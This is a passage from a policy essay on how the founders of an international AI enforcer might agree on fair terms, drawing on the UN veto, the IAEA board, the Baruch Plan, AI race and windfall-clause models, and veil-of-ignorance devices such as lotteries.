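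### The veto in the United Nations Charter

Most decisions in the League of Nations needed the agreement of every member present, so at its peak the League's Assembly had 58 possible vetoes. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, traces how the United Nations came to have five. The leaders of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China all wanted a veto on the Security Council. The Soviet Union opposed making a great power abstain when it was a party to the dispute, while the other three favoured abstention.

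James points out that the United States and Britain expected to have many friends on the Council, while the Soviet Union expected none, so each government's position suited the place it expected to have. But some uncertainty remained. In January 1945 President Franklin Roosevelt worried about what would happen if the Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the United States could not vote. A French diplomat wrote that the veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance, but could also keep the Council out of France's own affairs. Neither man knew which disputes would arise, and both took this as a reason for their own country to have a veto. A veto protects a great power fairly well against the disasters that worry Brennan and Buchanan's uncertain chooser.

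France had earlier signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and had tried to speak for the smaller states. As the founding conference in San Francisco approached, it accepted the seat and dropped their cause. By then, the three main Allied leaders had agreed at Yalta that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on using force.

Australia's Herbert Evatt, who led the smaller states' opposition, accepted that the powers that would do the fighting should have a veto over it, but not over attempts at conciliation. The great powers answered that even an investigation could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from that point. The leading members of an AI enforcer could make the same argument about inspections. The argument is not merely selfish, since ordering force against a great power could start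 a war.

Evatt predicted in a cable home that most countries would yield "under great pressure". A later cable, *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), gives the vote on his amendment as ten for, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absent. Belgium, Canada and India had supported Australia's general position but abstained. In *Evatt to Makin* (1945), he claimed that the amendment would have passed if the great powers had not made plain that they would refuse to sign the Charter. He was explaining his own defeat, however, and several Latin American delegations later resented the suggestion that they had abstained from the veto vote under pressure.

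However, the Americans' behaviour supports Evatt. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. In response to another proposal, he said that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia. This was the kind of threat Gruber later described, to go ahead without the others. In June a committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

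Power does not explain every detail of the UN Security Council veto. James argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes could all have been different. Only three vetoes were indispensable. Britain pressed for France's inclusion as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe, and the United States pressed for China's as a counterweight in Asia. Roosevelt also considered including Brazil for a while.

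The later histories of the permanent members also count against the sceptics' assumption that a state stays the same. The Communist government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat after the Soviet Union collapsed. France and Britain kept their vetoes after losing their empires. The founders of 1945 could not have predicted all this, but having a permanent seat made prediction less important. Each permanent member can also veto changes to the Charter, a power that Evatt tried and failed to remove.

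### Seats for the most advanced

The founders of the IAEA argued over board seats rather than vetoes. An American draft of 1955 proposed a board of sixteen: five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other main producers and contributors of material, and six for members elected by all the states. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from the agency's archives. Belgium, then one of the main producers of raw nuclear material, said producers should have seats "as a right". India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create a new colonial situation. Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be superior in atomic energy to prove it.

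The twelve states that revised the draft agreed on a board of 23. Five seats went to the members most advanced in atomic technology worldwide. Another five, in 1957, went to the most advanced members from regions the first five did not cover. Three were for producers of raw material and a supplier of technical assistance, and ten were elected. When 86 states met in 1956 to approve the statute, the drafters were reluctant to reopen the bargain, and two proposals to change it failed. Liberia proposed separating Africa from the Middle East so that each would have a guaranteed elected seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed guaranteeing two seats to the combined region, and Mexico warned that Latin America would then ask for a guarantee too.

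According to South Africa, the drafters had an unwritten understanding that one of three unassigned elected seats would go to Africa and the Middle East. The region's candidate lost the first election in 1957. In 1961 the member states voted to amend the statute to guarantee the region three elected seats, but at the same meeting they again failed to elect an African country. Britain then suggested inviting two African states to sit on the board without a vote, which a few members called second-class membership. The amendment came into force in 1963. Another amendment to the board's composition, adopted in 1999, still had not come into force by 2026.

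But the IAEA's statute did not give the powerful states vetoes. Each board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The statute also gives seats to the most advanced members without naming them, so a country can gain or lose a seat as its technology changes. This is much closer to Brennan and Buchanan's idea of a general rule than the UN Charter's list of permanent members is. However, the sitting board decides which members are most advanced, so current members help choose the next board.

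The leading states also had less to fear from the agency than from the Security Council. The agency's statute lets it apply safeguards to material and equipment supplied through it, to arrangements whose parties ask for them, and to a state's own activities when that state asks. None of this threatened the American, Soviet or British bombs. The leading states could accept being outvoted on a board that had no power to search their weapons plants, but a world enforcer would have the power to search their AI laboratories.

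### Enforcement without a veto

The United States proposed a much stronger authority in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech by the American delegate Bernard Baruch to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for this authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, control the world's uranium and inspect whatever it did not run itself. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

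The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the United States, even though the plan looks like a leader accepting a general rule. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and would share its knowledge in stages. One of the authority's first jobs would be to find the world's uranium and take control of it. Baruch said that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still have its bombs and would know more about everyone else's uranium.

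A country that could expect a majority on the Council also had much less to lose by giving up the veto than one that could not. As in the argument over abstention a year earlier, both powers could see that the same clause would affect them very differently.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers on the Soviet response to the plan. Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned it as a way to keep the American nuclear monopoly. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed verification altogether, and Stalin soon approved a proposal for international inspection. Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. Without a deal, the Soviet Union therefore faced a few years of weakness before it had its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

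The commission approved its report, including Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. President Truman called the vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. But the plan depended most on the Soviet Union, which could still veto it in the Security Council. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, says the plan effectively died in early 1947.

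The failure had causes besides each side's knowledge of its own position, so a charter with fairer stages might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes could each have been enough. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in the plan. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, later said that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

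Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing close parallels with AI. Some of the differences they list strengthen the sceptics' case. Once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, further weapons add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a state, so a country leading in AI could give up more by agreeing to stop than one leading in nuclear weapons. Other differences spread bargaining power more widely. Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI, and more countries can take part.

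### Why powerful founders gave anything up

The great powers of 1945 did accept some rules that limited them. Evatt counted 38 substantial Australian amendments, of which 26 succeeded at least in principle or became unnecessary because of other changes. One extended the General Assembly's right of discussion to anything within the scope of the Charter. The permanent members also promised that the Security Council would discuss every dispute brought to it. They must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, and they cannot pass a resolution without support from some elected members.

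Buchanan and Tullock's theory offers one explanation: a great power accepts a rule that suits members in general because it cannot tell whether it will usually want the Assembly to discuss a dispute or keep quiet. But great powers would make the same concessions if they needed other countries' consent. Uncertainty should lead founders to be fair to everyone, including countries whose signatures they don't need, whereas a need for consent should lead them to make concessions only to countries that can harm them by refusing.

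The negotiations over whether the veto should cover discussion fit the second explanation better. James reports that American leaders feared smaller states would withdraw their support if the Council lacked even limited authority over disputes involving the great powers. On 1 June 1945 Molotov demanded a veto over discussion. Truman's envoy raised the matter with Stalin five days later, and Stalin dropped the demand. Edward Stettinius, the American secretary of state, believed there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had held firm. James suggests that Stalin may have given way because he had already got what he wanted in Poland, which would be another kind of trade. The great powers kept their veto over the use of force, where the smaller states had no comparable leverage.

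Africa's treatment at the IAEA supports the same conclusion. The drafters could get the statute approved without a written guarantee for the region, and they did not include one. Africa got its guarantee after the agency had started work, when changing the statute required two-thirds of the votes in a conference where each member had one vote.

Uncertainty may still have some effect. The drafters of the IAEA statute may have described the most advanced members instead of naming them partly because they could not tell which countries those would be in twenty years. A founder may also treat more countries well because it is unsure whose help it will need later. But Roosevelt and the French diplomat, who expressed uncertainty most clearly in the UN record, were arguing for a privilege.

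If an AI enforcer's charter depends on consent, it will be fairest to the parties that could make the enforcer fail by staying out. These might include states that make chips or host large data centres, and companies whose engineers could move elsewhere. James Fearon's model of international bargaining predicts that they would have more reason to hold out for better terms if the charter were meant to last. A poor country with no chip industry or data centres has nothing comparable to withhold, so it would depend on the leading states being uncertain enough about their own futures to imagine themselves in its place.

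## The case that nobody yet knows who will lead after advanced AI

Some writers on AI think the sceptics' assumption that states rise and fall slowly will soon stop being true. Founders know roughly how strong they are today, but advanced AI could reorder the ranking within a few years, and nobody can be sure who will lead. On this view, the AI race itself puts founders behind a veil of uncertainty until somebody wins. They could agree on fair terms now because each of them might lose, but once somebody has won, the winner will have little reason to agree to anything.

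Buchanan and Tullock expected uncertainty to come from lasting, general rules. Here it comes from advanced AI's unpredictable effect on who will lead, so it could affect even a narrow agreement about a single technology. If the argument works, it would fix the weakest point in their case for a world enforcer, which is that an authority with only a few prohibitions leaves its founders too little to be unsure about.

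### Collaborating early, and what ignorance does to a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to the book's pages on collaboration, Bostrom thinks rival AI projects should start working together early, before they know which of them will benefit more. He also thinks they may find it easier to compromise than people expect, because extra wealth adds less to people's lives the more they already have. But he warns that this could change if, for example, wealth could buy extra years of life.

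Rivals know least about who will benefit at the beginning, when few governments or companies think the matter important enough to negotiate about. Bostrom therefore suggests starting with a "common good principle" that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and according to widely shared ethical ideals. A member of the reading group replied that everyone would support this until somebody gained an advantage. The principle is also easy to support because it leaves decisions about votes, vetoes and inspections for later.

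Bostrom's book also warns of a race in which rivals sacrifice safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modelled such a race a year earlier. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own success.

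Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. The table gives the chance of disaster in three races, calculated from their formulas.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

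When two teams know nothing about either's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. In the first two rows, that danger is enough to stop both teams from cutting safety. If each team learns its own capability, a weak team will take large risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise. If both teams know everything, the leader cuts safety far enough to stay ahead of its rival. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it builds an AI with only a 30% chance of working safely.

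Armstrong and colleagues point out that a team can be ignorant of its own capability, because organisations usually know what money and talent they have but not how hard AI will be to build or which approach will succeed. The founders of an enforcer could likewise know their present strength fully without knowing how much it will help them later.

The third row shows that ignorance helps much less when there are many teams. More information also doesn't always increase the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a later model in which countries that learn about one another may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close together. In that model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is worse than private knowledge only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Miles Brundage, an AI policy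 researcher whose comments appear in the reading group's guide, also doubted that safety and speed are always in conflict. For instance, customers might reward a careful company, which might then lead because it was careful.

### A promise that is cheap while nobody expects to win

The race model shows how ignorance affects rivals that have no agreement. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes an agreement designed to take advantage of that ignorance, in which AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's total output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues found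 no company in history that had earned enough to reach the 20% rate.

The promise costs little as long as no company expects to win. A shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeds, it will owe about $488 billion a year. After adjusting for the delay and the 99% chance of owing nothing, the paper estimates that the promise costs about $650 million, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

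The low odds also make the promise easier to defend in court. American law judges a company's donation by what its directors could expect when they agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, but they were reasonable pay for running what was then a small company.

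If the company in the example came to believe it had a 30% chance of success, the promise would then cost it about $19.5 billion on the paper's other assumptions, and its directors would have much more trouble justifying it to shareholders. The paper does not include this calculation. An agreement can therefore become harder to sign long before anyone has won.

O'Keefe and colleagues also give a reason for acting early that does not depend on the odds. They expect people to make better decisions while economic circumstances are "calm" than after some have become much richer and others resent it. For the same reason, they would have companies owe small amounts before any windfall arrives, so that the bodies distributing the money could settle their procedures while little money is at stake.

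Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Because the winner gives away part of the prize, losing matters less and companies have less reason to cut corners on safety. Bova and colleagues compared an "early" clause, signed before companies know anyone's capability, with a "late" one, signed when they know everyone's. Companies often had more reason to sign the late clause, because by then they could see how large a pledge would make the leader act safely and did not have to promise more. If uncertainty about the race helped mainly by acting as a veil, the early clause should have been easier to agree on. The early clause did better mainly when companies were bitter rivals, especially if there were many of them.

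An example with invented numbers shows why a known leader might still sign. Two companies have an enmity of 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.5. Both value a donated share of the prize at 60% of a share they keep. Without the clause, the leader has a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of disaster, so the race is worth 0.5 to it and nothing to its rival. If both pledge to give away 62.5% of the prize, the leader no longer needs to cut corners, and the race is worth 0.75 to the leader and 0.375 to its rival. The leader therefore signs even though it knows it will win. It would gain nothing from the clause only if it were already far enough ahead to be completely safe.

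An agreement can protect its members from losing to a rival and from a disaster that would hurt winner and loser alike. A leader sure of winning has no reason to insure against the first risk but would still worry about the second. "Now or never" is therefore a good argument only for protection against losing, although Bova and colleagues advise against waiting in either case, because it takes time to bring in every competitor.

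### What a guaranteed share is worth

Forethought's March 2026 paper is about insurance against losing. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources shortly before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1.

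Forethought assumes that both countries value resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth one point. Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is worth as much as going from 1 to 10. Winning the race is worth four points, and losing it is worth zero. If *p* is the probability that the United States wins, the race has an expected value of 4*p* points for the United States and 4(1 − *p*) for China.

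We can convert these points back into resources using each party's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it values as highly as a given gamble. For the race, this is 10^(4*p*) units for the United States and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) for China. At even odds, the race is worth two points to each country, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

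Whatever remains after both countries have received their certainty equivalents is the surplus from a deal:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

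Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes very one-sided as one side's victory becomes more likely. The United States will accept an even split as long as 4*p*, where *p* is its chance of winning, is no more than the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, or about 3.7. That allows *p* to be as high as 92.5%. China's limit is the same, so both countries will accept an even split when the American chance is between about 8% and 92%.

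The range of deals that both countries would accept is surprisingly wide. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, it would still take half rather than race, but it could hold out for nearly everything because China would accept less than a thousandth of the total. If each country had a 50% chance, so that neither had a stronger outside option, both would prefer any split between 1% and 99% to no deal. Equal odds make an even split an obvious compromise, but this uncertainty also gives the two countries the widest range of splits to argue over. Krasner found the same difficulty in radio and telecommunications.

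Forethought argues that the two countries should expect the surplus to shrink over time, whatever the odds are today. First, a good forecaster cannot expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction (in mathematical terms, the forecast is a martingale). If the United States expected its chance to rise from 80% to 85% next year, its estimate should already be 85%. Second, the surplus falls faster as the odds become more lopsided than it rises as they become more even. Suppose the American chance is 80% today and equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year. The surplus is 8,409 today and would be 9,353 at 70% or 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685.

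The favourite may still want to wait, because its bargaining position improves on average. Forethought replies that the weaker country can make up for this by offering a larger share today, and that both will then prefer to sign early.

However, the fall in the surplus overstates how much the countries would lose from a short delay. A deal signed next year would still divide all 10,000 units. The surplus falls because the countries' certainty equivalents rise on average. The countries lose certainty about their shares by waiting. If they always divide the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today. If it waited, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as highly as a guaranteed 6,091. China would value its own gamble as highly as a guaranteed 3,759. These two values add up to 9,850 units, so signing today is worth only about 150 units more to the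 two countries combined, even though the surplus is due to fall by more than 700. Forethought does not make this comparison.

If the two countries waited to negotiate until one had won, the other would lose almost everything. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how suddenly a lead could become decisive. The countries would have time to negotiate carefully if they could see a decisive lead coming several years ahead, but not if one might emerge between two rounds of talks.

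### Changing the assumptions

The results also depend on how much the countries want to avoid losing. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility for its two great powers, but in a simpler example it uses square-root utility, which implies less caution. The next table applies both to the same race and adds a third case, in which a country values every unit equally. Only the first row comes from Forethought's paper.

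| How a country values resources | Surplus at even odds | American chance of winning at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 8% to 92% |
| Square root | about 4,900 | 30% to 70% |
| Every unit equally | none | never |

In the last row, an even chance of winning is worth 5,000.5 units to each country, so together they would want 10,001 units, one more than the deal offers. A government might think this way if it wanted as much power as possible, for example to spread its ideology through space. Bostrom's warning about wealth that buys extra life suggests another reason it might.

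Defeat may also be less terrible than Forethought assumes, and states that expect to survive it have less need to insure against it through a deal. Suppose the loser could keep 1,000 units instead of 1, perhaps because its nuclear weapons still protected it, and a deal had 10,000 to divide. With logarithmic values, a country would then refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70%.

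Forethought also assumes that the two countries agree about the odds, though they don't have to agree exactly. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will still accept anything above 631 units. But if one country puts its own chance above about 92.5%, it will refuse an even split, and if both do, no split can satisfy them because each wants more than half. With square-root values, no split works once both put their own chances above about 70%. Secrecy could make both countries this confident, since each knows about its own unreleased systems but may see only what its rival has published.

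The race itself might also end in disaster, which Forethought's calculation leaves out. Suppose racing has a 30% chance of leaving both countries with 1 unit, and a deal would remove this danger. A country that was otherwise certain to win would then accept any deal that gave it more than 631 units. It would accept an even split if it thought the chance of disaster was at least 7.5%. If it valued every unit equally, it would need to think the chance was about 50%.

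A leader that is frightened enough of AI may therefore share even if it is sure of its own position. But this fear gives it a reason to share only with rivals whose racing creates the danger, because a country with no advanced AI projects has none to stop in return.

### How close the race is in late 2026

Among companies, the order is close and changes often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that competition intensified in 2025. In January 2026 it ranked an OpenAI model first with 50 points, followed by models from Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* (2026). By November, it had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

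Other rankings are just as close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a leaderboard that rates models by which of two answers people prefer. In March, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were not far behind. DeepSeek was 79 points below Anthropic, which by the usual formula for such ratings means that people would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

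Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks models, including some released in November, by their performance on work tasks. An Alibaba model is seventh, ahead of a Meta model and several versions of Anthropic's models, including one setting of Claude Fable 5.2. The models ranked eighth to fifteenth come from four companies in two countries. Their scores are within 40 points of one another, and each score has a margin of error of about 20 points.

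Among countries, the order has changed less. American companies held the top places in both January and March. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

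The American and Chinese governments therefore have a fair idea of who is ahead today, but they don't know whether a lead of a few months will matter. A small lead might grow until nobody could catch up if AI speeds up AI research, or it might never matter much if followers can easily copy each advance. The *p* in Forethought's model depends on which of these happens, and no leaderboard measures it. Published models also don't fully show what companies have, because the leading companies keep stronger systems to themselves.

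Companies probably face more uncertainty than states about whether they will lead. OpenAI could lose first place to Anthropic within a year, but the American government's position would not change, because both companies are in its territory. Smaller countries face the least uncertainty, since most governments can be fairly sure that neither they nor their companies will lead, even if they have no idea who will.

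### Who is at the table, and what they would agree on

The proposals of late 2026 do not bring together the founders who are most uncertain about one another. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN negotiation could include the United States and China, but most of the other countries there would not expect to lead.

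Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments whose uncertainty about each other is supposed to make a deal possible.

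Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation rather than an international authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported his call for a slowdown in September.

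A compulsory wait would hold back whichever company was ahead at the time, so companies that cannot predict the leader might well support it. But a company that leads today might also support rules that make it harder for others to catch up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). Companies might also support a slowdown because they fear a disaster. Their support fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence that the race has made them impartial.

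None of these proposals would divide future resources in the way Forethought has in mind. Even if the United States and China agreed on such a division, they would still have to settle the rules of an enforcer. They can split 10,000 units at any point, but a search either goes ahead or does not, and Forethought's formula is no help in deciding how many votes it needs. One way Forethought suggests to make a deal hold is for the two countries to jointly build a body to enforce it. They would then need a charter for that body before they could rely on the deal.

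If neither leader knew who would win the race, each would have a reason to want decent treatment for the loser, which in Forethought's model ends up with a tenth of what it has today. A general rule protecting every weak state would provide this, but so would permanent vetoes for both the United States and China. In the earlier example of five founders, a state with an even chance of staying ahead preferred a veto in its own name to either of the voting rules. Two leaders at even odds could readily agree to give each other vetoes. Forethought argues that the rest of the world would be better off with two powers than with one, because people could at least compare two systems and might be able to leave one for the other. But other countries would get this benefit as a side effect of the leaders' bargain and would still have no vote in the enforcer.

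## The case for building a veil into the founding procedure

Founders who are too certain about their own futures could try to make themselves less certain. Some orchestras audition players behind a screen, so that the judges cannot favour a friend or a former pupil. Vermeule finds veil rules with a similar purpose in the American Constitution. A screen works as well for one audition as for a thousand, so uncertainty created this way might suit an enforcer with only a few prohibitions, which is the case where Buchanan and Tullock's argument is weakest.

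But Vermeule's rules bind officials who work under an existing constitution, and nobody has the authority to impose a veil on the founders of a world enforcer. The founders would have to agree on the procedure themselves before they argued about votes and exemptions. A founder that could already tell it would lose a privilege under a fair procedure would have the same reason to reject the procedure as to reject a fair charter.

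### Writing the rules before the cases

Vermeule describes several ways to create uncertainty. Two of them, making decisions last and delaying their effect, depend on how far ahead people look. Two others, "prospectivity" and "generality", depend on how people write the rule.

Prospectivity means making a rule before the events it covers. For example, Congress can decide by law who becomes president if both the president and the vice-president die. If its members wait until that happens, they will know the possible successors and will try to put an ally in the White House. If they pass the law years earlier, they can't easily tell whom it will help.

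Brennan and Buchanan illustrated generality with their dairy farmer. Vermeule uses three imaginary laws to show that a rule needs to be both general and prospective. The first imposes the death penalty on anybody who steals from now on, so legislators who vote for it run at least a small risk that it will one day apply to their friends. The second imposes the same penalty on everybody who has stolen in the past. It is general, but legislators know whether they and their friends have ever stolen, so they can be sure that only outsiders will suffer. The third is prospective but not general, because it applies only to future thefts by people named Vermeule.

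A single charter clause could adopt both ideas by letting the enforcer punish only what happens after it has published a rule, and by barring any rule or exemption that names a state, company or site. A determined founder could still get around both restrictions.

A leading AI state could get around prospectivity by acting early. If it has already trained a very large AI system, it can ask for a limit just above that system's size. It can also keep a system that the new rule would forbid others to build. Unlike legislators passing a law against theft, who don't usually have stolen goods to protect, it already has advanced systems when it helps write the rule.

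A founder could get around a requirement of generality by describing itself without using its name. An exemption for "any state that had trained a system of a certain size by the end of 2026" might permanently cover only two countries. American courts have considered treating a law as suspect if it singles out a class that nobody can join or leave. Vermeule explains that the Supreme Court found this test too strict, because reasonable rules would also fail it, such as one requiring epileptics to hold a licence to operate dangerous machinery. Courts could instead ask whether a law is meant to punish, but then somebody has to judge its purpose. The founders of an enforcer might do better to require that every exempt class be open to newcomers and that members lose the exemption when they stop meeting its conditions.

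The American rules against singling people out also apply more strictly to punishments than to favours. Vermeule thinks this is defensible, partly because people resent a special burden more than missing a special benefit. An enforcer would need to be at least as strict about favours as about punishments, because the privilege its founders would most want is an exemption.

Later interpretation can also weaken the veil. When the Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, the majority limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that case, so the justices had less need to worry about which party the same reasoning would help next time. An enforcer's adjudicators could excuse a founder's laboratory with a similarly limited ruling. The charter could require them to publish their reasons and follow them in similar cases, but Vermeule points out that later interpreters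 can usually find some difference between two cases. If founders expect this, they gain little by being moderate now.

### Keeping drafters out of the jobs they create

A conflict-of-interest rule makes people sure they will not gain from their own decision, whereas a veil rule leaves them unsure whether they will. Vermeule cites the French assembly that wrote the constitution of 1791. At Robespierre's suggestion, its members barred themselves from the first legislature elected under the new constitution, because drafters who expected to sit in that legislature might have given it too much power. Vermeule notes that a veil rule would have filled the legislature at random, so the drafters could not tell whether they would be in it.

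The founders of an enforcer could copy the French rule by barring anyone who helps write the charter from working for the enforcer, or for any company it regulates, for ten years. This would stop a diplomat from designing a comfortable job for herself, but it would do little about the larger problem of states favoring themselves, because a state benefits from a permanent seat whichever of its citizens fills it. Applying the rule to states would require the United States and China either to write the charter and then stay off the council, or to let other countries write it. Neither is likely to agree, and an enforcer that neither supported could not do much.

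Strict rules also keep out useful people. The framers of the American Constitution considered barring members of Congress from every federal office until a year after their terms ended, but some delegates feared this would discourage talented and ambitious candidates. Madison's compromise bars a member only from offices that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, during the member's term, and only until the term ends. A member can therefore still take such an office after the term ends, or help a friend get it. The founders of an enforcer would face a similar choice, since many of the people who understand how to train advanced AI work for the companies the enforcer would inspect.

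Recusal is a milder rule, which replaces a decision-maker only when she has a stake in the case. The vice-president takes over if the Senate removes a president, so the Chief Justice presides over the trial instead. A charter could require a suspected state to give up its vote and withdraw its adjudicators from the case. The abstention rule that the great powers accepted in 1945 is similar.

When a suspected member is recused, its allies can still vote. In the example of five founders, a search might need the votes of all four members not under suspicion, so a single ally could block it. A state might also argue that a suspected data centre belongs to a private company, and that the state is therefore not a party to the case and can keep its vote.

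### Letting one founder cut and another choose

Two people can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The cutter knows what she likes but not which piece she will get, so she makes the pieces as equal as she can. The international treaty on deep-sea mining uses this method to divide mining sites.

The founders could use divide-and-choose for anything they can split into two similar parts. One leading state could divide the enforcer's senior posts into two lists, and the other could choose a list. The method can also improve a rule. One state could write the procedure for searching data centres, and its rival could then decide whose to search first.

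This creates uncertainty only if the cutter can't predict the choice. Suppose the chooser cares mainly about who runs inspections, and values that post at 6 and all the other posts together at 4. The cutter values the inspection post at 1 and the rest at 9. If the cutter knows this, it can put the inspection post on one list and everything else on the other. The chooser takes the inspection post, and the cutter keeps nine-tenths of what it wanted. Both are happy with the bargain, but the cutter knew from the start which list it would get.

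In this example, the other three founders get no senior posts, because cut-and-choose protects only the two states that do the cutting and choosing. It also assumes that both states will accept equal shares. A state that expects to win most of the posts by bargaining has no reason to agree to the procedure.

### Five uses for a lottery

The most direct way to make people uncertain is to draw lots. "Sortition", the selection of office-holders by lot, was once common, and a founding procedure could also use lots to decide other things. What a lottery hides depends on what it decides and when it takes place.

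| What the lot decides | Effect on the founders while they write the charter | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the charter | Little, because the drafters already know whom they represent | Makes it harder to bribe or instruct drafters in advance |
| Who gets which seat, after the drafting | Hides which powers each founder will have | Gives founders a reason to make the seats fair |
| Who judges each case | Small | Makes later bribery harder |
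| Which sites inspectors visit | Almost none | Stops officials from sparing their friends |
| Which of several rival drafts wins | Hides the winner, but not what each draft would do | Ends a deadlock |

Choosing drafters by lot would not put them behind a veil, because the draw comes before the drafting. Suppose each founder nominates twenty people and the founders draw a drafting committee from all the nominees. Before the draw, no founder knows which of its nominees will serve, so it would have to brief all twenty. But after the draw, each drafter still knows which country she comes from and can call her government. The founders could isolate the committee until it finished, but its members would still be loyal to their countries.

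A lottery between finished drafts has the opposite problem. Each founder would write before knowing whose draft would win, but would have no reason to write a fair one, because any concession would leave the founder worse off if its draft won and make no difference if it lost.

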